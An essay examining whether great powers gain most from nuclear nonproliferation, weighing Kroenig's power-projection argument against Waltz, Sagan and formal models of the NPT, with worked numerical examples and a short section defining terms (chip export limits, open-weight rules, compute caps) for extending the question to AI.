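# Do Great Powers Gain Most from Nonproliferation? The Power-Projection Argument and Its Extension to AI

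## The argument and the background it needs

Nuclear nonproliferation policy aims to keep nuclear weapons from states that do not yet have them. Its main legal instrument, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), opened for signature in 1968, and almost every country is now a member. Diplomats usually describe nonproliferation as a common good. A smaller body of scholarship treats it more as a great-power interest, an idea that the political scientist Matthew Kroenig has stated precisely.

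His power-projection argument starts from the fact that few states can send an army far beyond their borders. A state that acquires even a few nuclear weapons can make invading it too dangerous to try, but only states strong enough to invade it lose an option. *Beyond Optimism and Pessimism* (Kroenig 2009) therefore argues that the threat a new nuclear state poses to another country depends on that country's ability to project military power over it. The main reason is that the new arsenal limits the stronger country's freedom of action, the range of military and diplomatic moves it can make without unacceptable risk. Weak states may even benefit if the new arsenal constrains a more powerful rival. The argument implies that stopping the spread of nuclear weapons protects the great powers' freedom of action more than it protects small states' security.

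Earlier scholars had mostly argued about whether the spread of nuclear weapons makes the world as a whole safer or more dangerous. Kroenig asked how the effects differ between states. His answer fits either side of the older debate, since proliferation could be bad for everyone and still much worse for the United States than for Uruguay. He meant it as advice to Washington, not as a complaint against nonproliferation. In the paper's conclusion, which MR Online reposted, he wrote that foreign governments that decline to help stop a distant nuclear programme "understand" the consequences "perfectly well". Critics of American power reason in much the same way, but with opposite sympathies. *The Nonproliferation Complex* (2013), an essay on the agencies, think tanks and foundations that work on the subject, argues that the great powers have adapted a universal ideal to their own political interests.

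### The view it opposes

Officials who defend the Nonproliferation Treaty say that non-nuclear states gain more from it than the great powers do. Christopher Ford, then the US assistant secretary of state responsible for nonproliferation, said in a 2019 speech that its security benefits go to all members but "especially to the non-nuclear weapon states", because the regime helps keep the bomb from their neighbours and rivals. The speech, *U.S. Strength and Alliance Relationships*, is mostly about the role of American alliances.

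On this view, most governments worry mainly about their neighbours. If a neighbour builds a bomb, they must build one too, find a protector or live with the threat, and a bomb built in reply will alarm another state. Sagan (1996), in *Why Do States Build Nuclear Weapons?*, described the chain as proponents of this view see it: China tested a weapon in 1964; India, which had fought China in 1962, set off its own nuclear explosion in 1974; and Pakistan, with a stronger and recently hostile neighbour, then had to follow. Sagan thought this explanation inadequate on its own, because domestic politics and prestige also push states towards the bomb. Ford (2018), speaking at a treaty meeting in Geneva, quoted a 1966 American intelligence estimate that warned of a possible "snowball effect".

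The treaty is meant to stop proliferation from snowballing through an exchange of promises. A state that renounces the bomb alone takes a risk, but if its rivals renounce it too, and inspectors can check, none of them needs to arm. *The NPT Is Dead, Long Live the NPT!* (Horovitz and Schneider 2026) places this mutual expectation at the treaty's strategic core, with non-nuclear states abstaining because they expect their peers to abstain. The common view is that a middling state beside a hostile neighbour gains more from the exchange than a superpower with thousands of warheads, because the superpower can manage without it and the middling state often cannot.

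Joseph Nye, a Harvard scholar who had run nonproliferation policy in the Carter administration, offered a more guarded defence. According to *The Nonproliferation Complex*, he argued that the alternatives to an unequal distribution of nuclear weapons would have raised the risk of nuclear war, so both the haves and the have-nots had reason to accept the inequality. His conditions included that the haves keep their weapons for self-defence and reduce their reliance on them.

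The two views conflict less than their advocates suggest, because a treaty can both make a small state safer and leave a great power freer to intervene. The dispute is about which gain is larger, and that depends a good deal on what a few nuclear weapons can do.

### Deterrence, small arsenals and power projection

Deterrence means persuading an adversary not to act by making it expect to lose more than it would gain. Nuclear deterrence works mainly through the threat of retaliation. Enough weapons must therefore survive an attack and be able to reach something the attacker values, and the attacker must believe the government that holds them might use them. The Stimson Center's *Why Strategic Superiority Still Doesn't Matter* (2026) argues that deterrence requires a survivable force able to inflict unacceptable retaliation whatever the adversary does first, and that weapons beyond that add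 no security.

Kenneth Waltz, the best-known of the scholars who thought that more nuclear states might mean more peace, believed that weak states could deter strong ones. The National Interest's *Waltzing to Armageddon?* quotes him as holding that a minimal deterrent "deters as well as a maximal one", and that even poor countries can build one, since trucks can carry bombs in from a neighbouring country. He also held that large conventional armies lose their value against a nuclear state, because any serious use of them risks a nuclear reply. The power-projection argument depends on this claim about armies. A small nuclear force could be enough to keep an invader out even if it could not match a large one in a nuclear exchange.

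A small arsenal here means a few to a few dozen deliverable weapons. Fifield, in *A nuclear arms race is brewing in the Pacific*, cites a count of 12,241 warheads among the nine nuclear-armed states, and Asia Times puts the American and Russian share at nearly 90 per cent. Writers who defend small forces often have larger arsenals in mind than the ones meant here. Forsyth (2012), in *The Common Sense of Small Nuclear Arsenals*, supposes that a state with 100 weapons loses half of them to a surprise attack and notes that it could still strike back some fifty times. A state that began with ten would have five left, and would have to get them past whatever defences remained. Five may be enough, since Forsyth estimates that a single bomb over Mumbai on a workday would kill more than a million people. But a new nuclear state can be far less sure than an established one that any of its weapons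 will survive.

In *Exporting the Bomb* (2010), Kroenig counts a state as powerful relative to a potential nuclear state if it could invade that state with ground troops, and as weak if it could not. This is narrower than the ordinary meaning of power projection, which is the ability to fight on another state's territory. A regional state may be powerful relative to its neighbour and weak relative to everyone else, while the United States is powerful relative to nearly every state. Kroenig lists five ways in which a new nuclear arsenal harms powerful states more than weak ones, the most direct being the loss of the option to invade.

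Defining power projection as the ability to invade fits some cases poorly. The United States and Israel both attacked Iran in 2026, but Israel probably could not land and supply an army there. The definition would therefore class Israel as weak relative to Iran, even though Israel had military options that an Iranian bomb would have made more dangerous. A broader definition that included air strikes and blockades would count more states as having military freedom to lose.

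### What the treaty requires

Article IX of the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, as published by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that manufactured and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China qualify. Any other state can join only as a non-nuclear-weapon state, so India, which first tested in 1974, would have to give up its weapons to join. Horovitz and Schneider count five nuclear-weapon states and 186 non-nuclear-weapon states in the treaty. India, Pakistan and Israel never signed. North Korea joined, then announced its withdrawal in 2003. The Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty (NPT) at a Glance* puts the membership at 190, or 191 with North Korea.

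The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty places most of its specific duties on non-nuclear members. Article II forbids them to receive or make nuclear weapons, or to seek help in making them. Article III requires them to accept safeguards (inspections and accounting by the International Atomic Energy Agency) on all nuclear material in their peaceful activities. In Article I, the five nuclear-weapon states promise not to transfer nuclear weapons to anyone and not to help any non-nuclear state build them. This promise is a small concession for a government that had no wish to share its weapons, and it assures each of the five that the other four will not share theirs.

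Some terms apply to both classes. Article IV confirms every member's right to peaceful nuclear energy and commits all members to exchanging equipment and knowledge for it. Article VI commits every member to negotiate in good faith on ending the nuclear arms race and on disarmament, but it sets no deadline and provides for no inspections. Article X allows a member to leave on three months' notice if extraordinary events have jeopardized its supreme interests. The NPT sets no numerical limit on the arsenals of the five nuclear-weapon states, and no other treaty has capped American and Russian strategic forces since New START expired in February 2026.

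The main burden thus falls on the states without the bomb, as Jozef Goldblat, a writer on the law of arms control, observed. A state may accept the heavier duty because it expects the larger benefit, as a householder by the river may pay more for the flood wall. The treaty's critics, who often infer from this burden that the benefits must go to the states with the bomb, are therefore mistaken.

### Motive, effect and share

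Writers on this subject tend to run together three questions that need different evidence.

One question is why the great powers promoted nonproliferation. *Durable institution under fire?*, a study of the treaty's prospects, draws on earlier research to list several aims of the superpowers, including maintaining their military advantages, keeping influence over their allies, and avoiding entanglement in nuclear wars among weaker states. Only the first is clearly a power-projection motive. A superpower that fears being drawn into someone else's nuclear war is concerned for its own safety, and the small states nearest to such a war would have at least as much reason to be afraid. Diplomatic records and patterns of behaviour can help to distinguish these motives.

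The question of effect is whether a small nuclear arsenal actually restrains a stronger state. Officials' beliefs cannot answer it, because officials can be wrong. The evidence has to come from wars and crises, and it is hard to interpret because nobody can observe whether the stronger state would have invaded had the target lacked nuclear weapons.

Who gains most from nonproliferation depends on the measure. Military options kept open, risk of attack, lives in danger and money saved on weapons can each give a different ranking. Defenders of the treaty have sometimes avoided the comparison. *Fears Of States Without Bomb* (1968), an article in the New Zealand newspaper The Press, reports that when the United States was trying to win over doubtful non-nuclear governments in May 1968, its ambassador Arthur Goldberg told them to ask whether the treaty made a country more secure than before. That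 is a sensible test for a government deciding whether to sign, but it cannot show whether the United States gained more.

Even if American officials opposed an Iranian bomb only to keep open the option of invading Iran, their motive would not show that a bomb would close that option. They may overrate a few warheads that air strikes could destroy on the ground. Nor would their motive show who gains most from an Iran without the bomb. Kuwait could not invade Iran, so by Kroenig's test it has no freedom of action to lose. But it lies just across the Gulf, and most of its people live in and around one city. The United States gains more in military options, but Kuwait probably gains more if the measure is the share of the population at risk.

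### Three kinds of small state

The Kuwaiti case also shows that "small states" is too broad a category. "Small" here means weak relative to a great power, so the category includes countries as rich and populous as Japan. Small states can be in three relevant situations, and a state can move from one to another.

Kroenig's reasoning implies that the treaty puts states that fear intervention by a stronger one at a real disadvantage, because it denies them a weapon that might have deterred the intruder. Ukraine is the obvious example. It transferred the Soviet-era weapons on its territory to Russia and joined the NPT, and in return Russia pledged in 1994 to respect its borders. Russia broke the pledge, and Horovitz and Schneider note that some observers now think Ukraine's decision was naive. A state in this position may still gain something if the treaty also keeps the bomb from a neighbour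 it distrusts.

Other states rely on a great power's protection, as most NATO members, Japan and South Korea do. NATO (2018) credits American diplomacy, backed by nuclear guarantees, with a significant part in persuading US allies to join the treaty. The weakness in such guarantees, as Sagan pointed out, is that the protector would fear retaliation if it answered an attack on its ally. An adversary that acquires nuclear weapons may therefore deter the intervention the ally relies on. Because these allies' security depends largely on the great power's freedom of action, the contrast at the heart of the power-projection argument is much less sharp for them. According to Horovitz and Schneider, these states now talk most about building their own weapons, but they are not the loudest critics of the treaty's inequality.

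A third group of states has no likely invader and little need for a protector. Many of their governments never considered building a bomb, and according to NATO, their main incentive for joining the treaty was technical and financial help with peaceful nuclear technology. Kroenig would expect them to care little about a new nuclear state in a distant region. They lost little by giving up an option they were not going to use, and the treaty's direct benefit to their security is probably modest too.

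### Terms for artificial intelligence

Whether limits on artificial intelligence would favour today's leaders in the same way depends partly on the kind of limit. A limit on spread keeps a technology from those who lack it and leaves its holders free to build and use it. One example is a ban on exporting advanced chips, processors that do enormous numbers of calculations in parallel. Developers use them to train and run frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Another example is a rule against releasing open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters, the numbers that determine how a model responds, so that others can run and alter it. Such a rule binds the developer, but it is still a limit on spread because the developer may build the model and use it. A limit on development restricts what the leading developers themselves may build, for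 instance by capping the computing power used to train a single model. Articles I and II of the NPT are a limit on spread. Article VI commits the parties to negotiations towards restricting the holders as well, but leaves the terms open.

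## Theory: why a small arsenal costs strong states more than weak ones

Kroenig explains why a state that cannot invade the new nuclear state avoids each of his five costs, though he does not present them as a complete list. Much of the reasoning depends on Waltz's claim that a small arsenal can deter a much stronger opponent, so Waltz's reasons for this claim also matter here.

### The five costs

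The first thing a strong state loses when a weak state builds a small arsenal is the option to intervene. Waltz (1981), in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, explained how a weak state could remove that option. He argued that a government can sensibly start a conventional war if it thinks success is probable, but can attack a nuclear state only if it thinks success is assured, because one surviving warhead could destroy one of its cities. He applied this to China, whose missiles were unreliable and whose bombers were obsolete. The Soviet Union might have destroyed nearly all of them on the ground. Waltz asked what political aim would be worth risking three eastern Soviet cities, with no way of being sure that Moscow would escape.

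China had well over a hundred missiles by then, many more than a new nuclear state would have. Waltz thought the logic held for much smaller forces. A poor state could deploy ten real weapons and ten dummies and let its enemies guess at a larger number. Deterrence could even begin before a test, since Egypt could not know whether Israel had no warheads, ten or twenty. He added that defenders usually care more about keeping their territory than attackers care about taking it. A weak state's threat to use the bomb is especially believable because it could lose a conventional war very quickly.

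A small arsenal cannot deter a weak state from invading, because a weak state, as Kroenig defines it, could not have landed an army anyway. This step of the argument holds by definition, but it shows only that weak states avoid one kind of harm, and they may still suffer others.

The new arsenal also weakens strong states' threats. Strong states often get what they want by threatening force, but this works only if the target believes the threat. Kroenig argues that a threat to invade a nuclear state is hard to believe, so the strong state loses bargaining power as well as the option to fight. The lost bargaining power could easily be the larger loss, because governments threaten more often than they invade and a threat that works uses few resources. A weak state loses no such power because it could not have made these threats before.

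The third harm Kroenig lists is entanglement: because a strong state can put troops into a region, a crisis that a new arsenal sets off there may pull it in. This seems to conflict with his claim that the arsenal takes away the strong state's option to intervene, but both can be true if the arsenal makes crises more frequent and each intervention more dangerous. Waltz expected the United States and the Soviet Union to risk no more in other people's crises than they had risked in their own, and to draw back when a regional dispute threatened to turn nuclear. If he was right, entanglement does little harm to great powers, and the problem falls to the states they leave behind. Distant weak states stay out either way, but a weak neighbor is in the crisis from the start, whether or not it has an army to send, and Kroenig's reasoning leaves it out.

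Strong states must also spend diplomatic, military and intelligence effort on stopping new programmes and watching new arsenals. Waltz gives an example in order to criticise such spending. In 1967 Robert McNamara, the American defense secretary, half-heartedly proposed a $5 billion missile defence against China, while saying that the United States could destroy China's entire nuclear force and devastate its society. Kroenig expects weak states to spend less because they have less to fear. But a government that succeeds in stopping a programme keeps its option to intervene, so it loses both that option and the resources it spent only if the effort fails. Chappell (2021), in *Literature Review*, a chapter on research into nuclear proliferation, lists a nuclear arms race instead of diverted resources when summarising Kroenig's theory. An arms race would make the difference between strong and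 weak states less clear, since the new nuclear state's neighbours would have to pay for it too.

The last cost is a loss of influence over allies. Powerful states gain influence by offering protection, and an ally with its own bomb needs that protection less. According to *Nuclear Reactions* (Bell 2021), Britain used its nuclear weapons in the 1950s partly to act more independently of the United States. Waltz thought this loosening of alliances would be slight. He argued that NATO survived the British and French bombs because both countries remained weak in conventional arms and still depended on Washington. He also expected a nuclear Israel to become less dependent on the United States but not fully independent, since it then received American aid worth a seventh or an eighth of its national product each year.

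Weak states cannot protect other states, so they have no influence from doing so to lose. But some of them rely on a stronger state's protection and may lose security, a loss that Kroenig's list leaves out.

### How weak states can gain

In 2010 Kroenig used the Iranian nuclear programme to illustrate his corollary that weaker rivals may benefit from proliferation. He classed Russia and China as middle powers with limited spheres of influence, and thought they might see an advantage in an Iranian bomb because it would constrain the United States. By the same reasoning, he expected states to give sensitive nuclear assistance (help with weapon design, weapons-grade material or the plants that make it) mainly to countries they could not invade, especially when giver and receiver shared an enemy. He expected states that depended on a superpower's protection to be more reluctant, for fear of angering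 it. *The Nuclear Revolution, Relative Gains, and International Nuclear Assistance* reports that the record of such transfers fits this account.

The benefit is probably narrower than it sounds. A bomb in Iran protects Iran but does not directly help a weak state on another continent that also fears the United States. If Washington gives up on the Gulf, it may even have more forces available to use against that state. The weak state gains only indirectly, for instance if American ships and aircraft have to stay near Iran, or if the bomb keeps a friendly government in Tehran from falling.

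### An example with invented numbers

Suppose a great power could invade a certain country, gaining 10 and losing 2. The option is worth 8. The country then builds a few bombs, and the great power puts the chance of nuclear retaliation at 5 per cent and the damage at 200, for an expected loss of 10. Invading is now worth 8 minus 10, or −2, so the great power does not invade, and the arsenal has made it 8 worse off. A state that could never have invaded loses nothing, because it had no such option to begin with.

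Even a 4 per cent chance of retaliation cancels the gain, since 4 per cent of 200 is 8. The great power's stake matters just as much. If the invasion were worth 30 to it, the great power would still expect to gain 18 at a 5 per cent risk, and it would invade.

The same arithmetic applies to threats. Before the target had the bomb, the great power could have demanded a concession worth 9 to it, and the target, expecting an invasion otherwise, might well have agreed. Once an invasion is worth −2 to the great power, the target can refuse.

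In this example, the invasion would also have rescued a small neighbour, perhaps from occupation by the country with the new bomb, and the rescue is worth 50 to that neighbour. A weak rival of the great power would have lost 5 from the invasion, because the target is its friend. The table shows what each state can expect, assuming that any retaliation falls on the great power alone.

| | No bomb | 1% chance of retaliation | 5% chance of retaliation |
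|---|---|---|---|
| Great power's decision | Invades | Invades | Stays out |
| Great power | +8 | +6 | 0 |
| Small neighbour | +50 | +50 | 0 |
| Weak rival | −5 | −5 | 0 |
| Distant weak state | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At a 5 per cent risk, the neighbour loses 50 and the great power loses 8. The rival gains 5, consistent with Kroenig's corollary. At a 1 per cent risk, the great power still invades and bears the entire expected loss of 2 from the new arsenal, while the neighbour loses nothing.

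The ranking changes at 4 per cent, where deterrence begins to work. Below that, the great power is the only loser. Above it, the great power's loss stops growing because it can always decline to intervene, while the neighbour's loss jumps from zero to 50. This is a problem for the power-projection argument, which depends on small arsenals being able to deter, because better deterrence also means a greater loss for states that were counting on rescue.

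The great power could still be the largest single loser if many countries built bombs, since it would lose the option of intervening against each of them. If seven countries did so, it would lose 8 each time, or 56 in total, which is more than the 50 any one neighbour would lose. But if each of the seven had a neighbour hoping for rescue, those neighbours would together lose 350.

### When the option was worth little

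The example assumes that the great power wanted to invade. If it did not, the ability to invade matters little. The United States had no plans to invade Britain or France when they built nuclear weapons, and Waltz observed that American relations with new nuclear states were much the same before and after they acquired them. The United States helped Britain acquire and keep its nuclear force but opposed France's.

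Chappell similarly objects that, by Kroenig's reasoning, powerful states should feel threatened by every new nuclear state within their reach. Yet the United States, he says, did not judge the threat serious enough to use force against Iraq in 1981, Syria in 2007 or Iran in 2015. He would explain such differences by how leaders perceive the other state and its intentions.

Kroenig has a reasonable answer to the second point, because declining to bomb a nuclear programme does not show indifference to it. A strike may do more harm than good, and a government may prefer sanctions or a deal. The British case is a stronger objection, but it does not refute his rule. Waltz himself called friendliness and hostility "transient qualities", and thought the Soviet Union would prefer neighbours without nuclear weapons however they leaned at the time. Iran was an American partner until 1979. The ability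 to invade a friendly state therefore has a little value, in case the friendship ends. It seems best to amend Kroenig's rule so that a state's loss depends on both whether it can invade and how likely it is to want to. A state that cannot invade still loses nothing, but the loss will vary a good deal among powerful states.

### Kuwait and the problem of protection

Kuwait is a real counterpart to the small neighbour in the example. Iraq occupied it in August 1990, and an American-led coalition drove Iraqi forces out early the next year. Barry Posen, a political scientist at MIT, asked what would have happened if Iraq had had nuclear weapons.

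Chappell quotes the lesson that K. Sundarji, a former head of the Indian army, drew from the Gulf War: "don't mess with the United States without nuclear weapons". If he was right, the coalition would have stopped at the Saudi border had Iraq been nuclear-armed. The United States would then have lost influence in the Gulf and a good deal of prestige. Kuwait would have lost its independence, which is a much greater loss.

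Waltz's reasoning suggests that the coalition might have gone ahead. He held that nuclear threats protect territory that clearly belongs to a state but carry little weight where claims are disputed. He cited Steven Rosen's remark that it is difficult to imagine Israel committing national suicide to hold on to Hebron. For the same reason, an Iraqi threat to destroy a city over Kuwait, which Iraq had seized only months earlier, would have been hard to believe. In the example's terms, a coalition that promised to stop at the Iraqi border might have run a 1 per cent risk, and one that marched on Baghdad a far higher risk. The bomb would then have kept the United States from overthrowing Saddam Hussein but not from rescuing Kuwait, which would fit Kroenig's ranking well.

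Posen (2006), in *We Can Live with a Nuclear Iran*, similarly distinguished invading a country from defending its neighbours. He wrote that Iran's forces could inflict significant losses on an invading American army, but that without vast and very expensive improvements they could not defeat one sent to protect the Gulf states. This suggests that the Gulf states' protectors would have much less need to fight on Iranian soil. Because he was comparing conventional forces, his point does not settle whether an Iranian bomb would deter those protectors.

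To free Kuwait in 1991, the coalition bombed Baghdad and sent troops into southern Iraq, and Iraqi leaders could not have been certain where it would stop. Waltz warned that the last thing anyone should want is to make a nuclear state feel desperate. If Iraq had had nuclear weapons, defending Saudi Arabia would have been much safer than attacking to recover Kuwait. A small state facing a nuclear neighbor would therefore do better to have its protector's troops in place before an invasion than to hope for them afterwards.

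Waltz would also have questioned whether Iraq would have invaded Kuwait at all, since he claimed, as The National Interest reports, that a nuclear Iraq would be more cautious than a non-nuclear one. That is possible, but it is at least as easy to imagine Saddam Hussein invading with more confidence if he believed that no one would dare to eject him.

The Kuwaiti case is consistent with Kroenig's mechanism, since Kuwait would have lost its rescuer only if an Iraqi bomb had restrained the United States. But his ranking, in which strong states lose more than weak ones, holds only if the coalition would have rescued Kuwait anyway.

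### Bullying

A new nuclear state might also threaten its neighbours directly. In Kroenig's framework, this threat does not harm neighbours that could not invade the new nuclear state, although they live within its reach. Posen wrote that a nuclear Iran might demand that its neighbours raise oil prices, cut production, or stop cooperating with the United States. He answered this concern by pointing out that many of these neighbours are allies of a stronger state.

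Waltz thought nuclear blackmail would seldom work. It could succeed when only one country had the bomb, and American threats may have helped get Soviet troops out of Azerbaijan in 1946. It could also succeed when the threatening state had already lost many soldiers in the same war, as the United States had in Korea by 1953. Otherwise he found the threat not credible, because a state that carried it out would have to fear punishment from another nuclear power.

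Bell doubts any rule that covers all new nuclear states. He cites a 1963 American intelligence estimate in which analysts judged that a limited nuclear capability was unlikely to change China's foreign policy much, then wrote in the next paragraph that Chinese policy would probably become more assertive. The State Department's acting intelligence chief added a footnote calling the two statements "somewhat inconsistent". Bell thinks scholars have not done much better. Their most prominent theory, the nuclear revolution, holds that a state sure it can strike back is safe from conquest, has little left to fight for, and should therefore become calmer. He objects that this implies the same effect on every state, when the effects have varied widely.

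Pakistan threatened early nuclear use to deter Indian retaliation while it carried on low-level aggression and subversion against India, with Kashmir as a main aim. Britain used its weapons to reassure doubtful allies and maintain its existing position. The United States took on alliances around the world after 1945 while demobilising its army. Bell's theory of nuclear opportunism explains such differences by whether a state faces a serious territorial threat or a war, whether it has a senior ally, and whether its power is rising or declining.

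Bell argues that some new nuclear states will become more aggressive and others will not, so a neighbour has to work out which kind it faces. But his Pakistani case is poor evidence that the bomb lets the strong bully the weak. India is the larger power, and Pakistan's weapons took away India's freedom to retaliate, as one would expect from Kroenig's theory.

A state that already outguns a small neighbour hardly needs a bomb to frighten it. Iraq took Kuwait with tanks but had no way to keep the rescuers out. So for the weakest states, much of the danger of bullying is the danger of losing a protector. The bomb itself is a greater danger to a neighbour that tanks cannot easily reach, such as an island or a country with strong defences, because a nuclear threat does not depend on crossing its border.

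### Counting losses in absolute or relative terms

The sums above treat the great power's 8 and the neighbour's 50 as amounts of the same thing, which may not be true. Suppose the great power's whole stake in its security is 1,000 and the small state's is 50. Losing 8 would then take less than 1 per cent of the great power's stake, while losing 50 would destroy the small state.

The choice of measure matters most when the small state's loss is moderate. A new arsenal might reduce its security by 5, perhaps because its protector now hesitates a little longer. The great power's loss of 8 is larger in absolute terms, but the small state has lost a tenth of its security, so either could fairly claim to have lost more.

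Kroenig is concerned with what he calls America's "dominant strategic position", but a country can lose some of its dominance while its people remain as safe as before. One can fairly defend his measure on the grounds that governments act to protect their position, so it is the right one for predicting who will work hardest against proliferation. Prediction was much of his purpose, but the measure is a weaker guide to whose people are safer when proliferation fails.

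### Between Waltz and Sagan

Waltz and Sagan set out the best-known version of the older debate about proliferation in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*. Waltz argued that nuclear war would be so obviously disastrous that leaders would avoid anything that might lead to it. He favoured a slow spread, which would give states time to learn the limits that nuclear weapons place on them. He thought the alternative for some countries was a ruinous conventional arms race and a high risk of war.

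Scott Sagan replied that military organisations and civilian bureaucracies control nuclear weapons, according to his summary on Stanford FSI's *Arms Control* page, rather than states that each act like a single careful person. According to Knopf's *Recasting the Proliferation Optimism-Pessimism Debate* (2002), Sagan argued that biases common in military organisations incline them towards preventive war and lead them to neglect the survival of their weapons and protection against accidents. Arms Control Wonk's *Kenneth Waltz* (2009) called the contest unfair, because Sagan has to be right only once and Waltz every time.

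Knopf points out that the two sides use the same tests. Both ask whether anyone will attack a state while it is still building its arsenal, whether enough of its weapons could survive a first strike, and whether it can prevent accidental or unauthorised use. These tests concern the danger of war in general, whereas Kroenig asked which countries would suffer most.

Waltz came closest to the question when he wrote that small nuclear states would do less damage to others than the superpowers would, even while destroying themselves, and that the spread of the weapons threatened to make wars more intense locally but not globally. So even the best-known optimist about proliferation expected the remaining danger to fall on the new nuclear states and their neighbors. He also wrote that a measured and selective spread did not run against American interests. Kroenig holds nearly the opposite. Both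 believe that small arsenals restrain strong states, but Waltz was thinking of the wars this would prevent, and Kroenig of the options the United States would lose.

Kroenig's five costs leave out accidents and fallout, which can harm a country whether or not it could have invaded its neighbour. He might reply that this harm reaches everyone and so leaves the difference between states unchanged. That would be true if the harm fell evenly, but fallout is usually heaviest near the explosion, and many of the countries near a new nuclear state are weak by his definition. The risk would still have to be fairly large to reverse his ranking on its own. If an accident would cause a neighbour a loss of 300 and a distant great power none, its probability would have to be nearly 3 per cent for the neighbour's expected loss to match the great power's 8. Knopf would also count the economic, health and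 environmental costs of a weapons programme, most of which fall on the country that builds the bomb.

Sagan's argument also casts doubt on the premise that Kroenig shares with Waltz. If a new nuclear state fails to hide and protect its weapons, a stronger state may conclude that it can destroy them on the ground. In the example, the risk of retaliation might drop from 5 per cent to 1, and the invasion would go ahead. Waltz thought such confidence was very hard to achieve. He noted that in 1962 American air commanders promised to destroy 90 per cent of the Soviet missiles in Cuba but would not guarantee the rest. Still, the more careless new nuclear states are, the more freedom the great powers keep and the more danger people living nearby face.

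## Formal models: a treaty the superpowers enforce and most states accept

Kroenig's five costs explain why a strong state would want to stop the spread of the bomb, but nearly every state without the bomb also joined the treaty. Some political scientists have tried to explain both with formal models, in which they specify each player's goals and options and then deduce what it will choose. The models can also be used to estimate roughly how the gains are divided.

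### Cartel or grand bargain

Scholars have usually read the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as either a cartel or a grand bargain. On the cartel reading, the United States and the Soviet Union imposed an unequal treaty on everyone else, much as dominant firms might keep competitors out of a market. On the grand-bargain reading, the states without the bomb gave up the right to build it in return for peaceful nuclear technology and a promise of eventual disarmament. The Carnegie Endowment (2010) takes the second view, arguing that nobody could force these states to give up that right, any more than they could force the nuclear powers to disarm, so the rules had to satisfy their core interests.

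Neither the cartel reading nor the bargain reading fits the whole record. Gibbons (2021) notes that Ireland and others had been asking for such a treaty since the 1950s, before the superpowers had decided that widespread proliferation was a danger to them. Victims of a cartel would be unlikely to ask for it. But the superpowers also made several threats, which a pure bargain should not have needed.

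### Why the superpowers need willing members

*Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (Coe and Vaynman 2015) combines the two readings in a game-theoretic model. The players are two superpowers, each with its own allies and clients, and the states that might build a bomb. Most of these states prefer a world with few nuclear powers to one with many, and will forgo the bomb if they expect others to do so. A few, the "spoilers", want the bomb whatever the others do.

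Each superpower would like the other's client states not to have nuclear weapons, but may see some advantage in letting its own clients have them. Either superpower can press a state to give up a weapons programme, though doing so leaves the superpower somewhat worse off.

An example with invented numbers shows why the cost matters. Suppose thirty states could build the bomb and four of them are spoilers. Stopping one state costs 5, and each of the two superpowers values a world in which none of the thirty has the bomb at 15. If the superpowers had to coerce all thirty, the total cost would be 150, or 75 each, which is far more than the benefit. If twenty-six hold back willingly, the total falls to 20, or 10 each, and each superpower gains 5. With six spoilers, the superpowers would break even.

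Even the states that would join willingly need the superpowers to coerce the four spoilers. If the spoilers build bombs, other states could follow, as American analysts feared in 1966, and a treaty that relied on goodwill alone could lose most of its members.

One superpower acting alone would give up 20 to gain 15. It would also risk restraining its own clients while its rival quietly armed others. According to the reviews that Maddux (2017) introduced in *Article Review Forum 68*, Coe and Vaynman chose the word "collusion" because the superpowers reached their understanding in private, sometimes disguised it, and acted against the interests of certain states.

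Coe and Vaynman argue that the superpowers could have pushed for a treaty in the 1950s, but that well into the 1960s each still hoped to gain from arming selected clients. They think both changed their minds after seeing allies become harder to manage once they had the bomb, as France did for Washington and China for Moscow. This loss of influence over allies is the last of Kroenig's five costs. On this account, the treaty serves great-power interests, but the option of invading other states plays little part.

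The historian Leopoldo Nuti, one of the reviewers, doubts this explanation. He gives more weight to Moscow's fear of a West German bomb and to the growth of Soviet nuclear forces, which left both superpowers vulnerable and anxious to stabilise Europe.

### The test on superpower reactions

To test the theory, Coe and Vaynman used a data set of how the superpowers reacted when states failed to join the treaty or broke it. They report that the data support their predictions that the superpowers would jointly press such states and that neither would help one in order to gain a client. Nuti, despite his doubts about the treaty's origins, agrees that they offer abundant evidence that the superpowers colluded by cooperating over suspicious nuclear activity, pressing reluctant states to join and withholding support from states that wanted the bomb.

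They also conclude, contrary to earlier studies, that the treaty and its enforcement have substantially reduced proliferation. Their theory suggests one reason earlier studies might have missed the effect. If a state holds back because its neighbours do, it benefits from the treaty whether or not it has signed, so comparing members with non-members will understate the treaty's effect.

Data on the superpowers' reactions mainly help test the cartel half of the theory. They can show the superpowers policing a few states together, but they provide little evidence of whether the other states complied willingly, because compliance gave the superpowers nothing to react to.

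Enforcement was also uneven. Nuti cites Balazs Szalontai's finding that Moscow did not criticise India's 1974 nuclear test, partly because a nuclear India might help to balance China. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, Washington wanted Pakistan's help more than it wanted to stop Pakistan's bomb. Harold Brown, the American defence secretary, said of the objection to Pakistan's programme that "we will now set that aside for the time being". Nuti infers that both superpowers enforced nonproliferation when they had no more urgent priorities. That weakens the claim of steady collusion, but the result in South Asia fits the model fairly well, since nobody stopped India, and Pakistan then built a bomb too.

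### Verdier's local arms races

In *Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime*, Verdier (2008) starts by treating proliferation as many separate contests between pairs of local rivals, such as Brazil and Argentina. Each contest is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by arming whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither armed than if both did.

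Verdier writes *z* for the intensity of the rivalry and *c* for the cost of building the bomb. If neither state arms, both get 0. A state that arms alone gets *z* − *c*, and its unarmed rival gets −*z*. If both arm, neither gains influence over the other, and each loses *c*. If *z* is 10 and *c* is 4, a state gets 6 by arming alone, −10 if only its rival arms, and −4 if both arm, so both will arm if left to themselves.

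The nuclear powers, which Verdier treats as a single player and calls the cartel, offer each state a contract. It has a reward *a* for giving up the bomb, a penalty *d* for refusing to join, and a penalty *s* for joining and then cheating. Inspectors fail to catch a cheat with probability *q*. The reward and the threat together must make up for what the state gives up, and the solution that Verdier thinks closest to the actual treaty is

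*a* = *z* − *c* − *d* and *s* = *d* + (*z* − *c*) × *q*/(1 − *q*).

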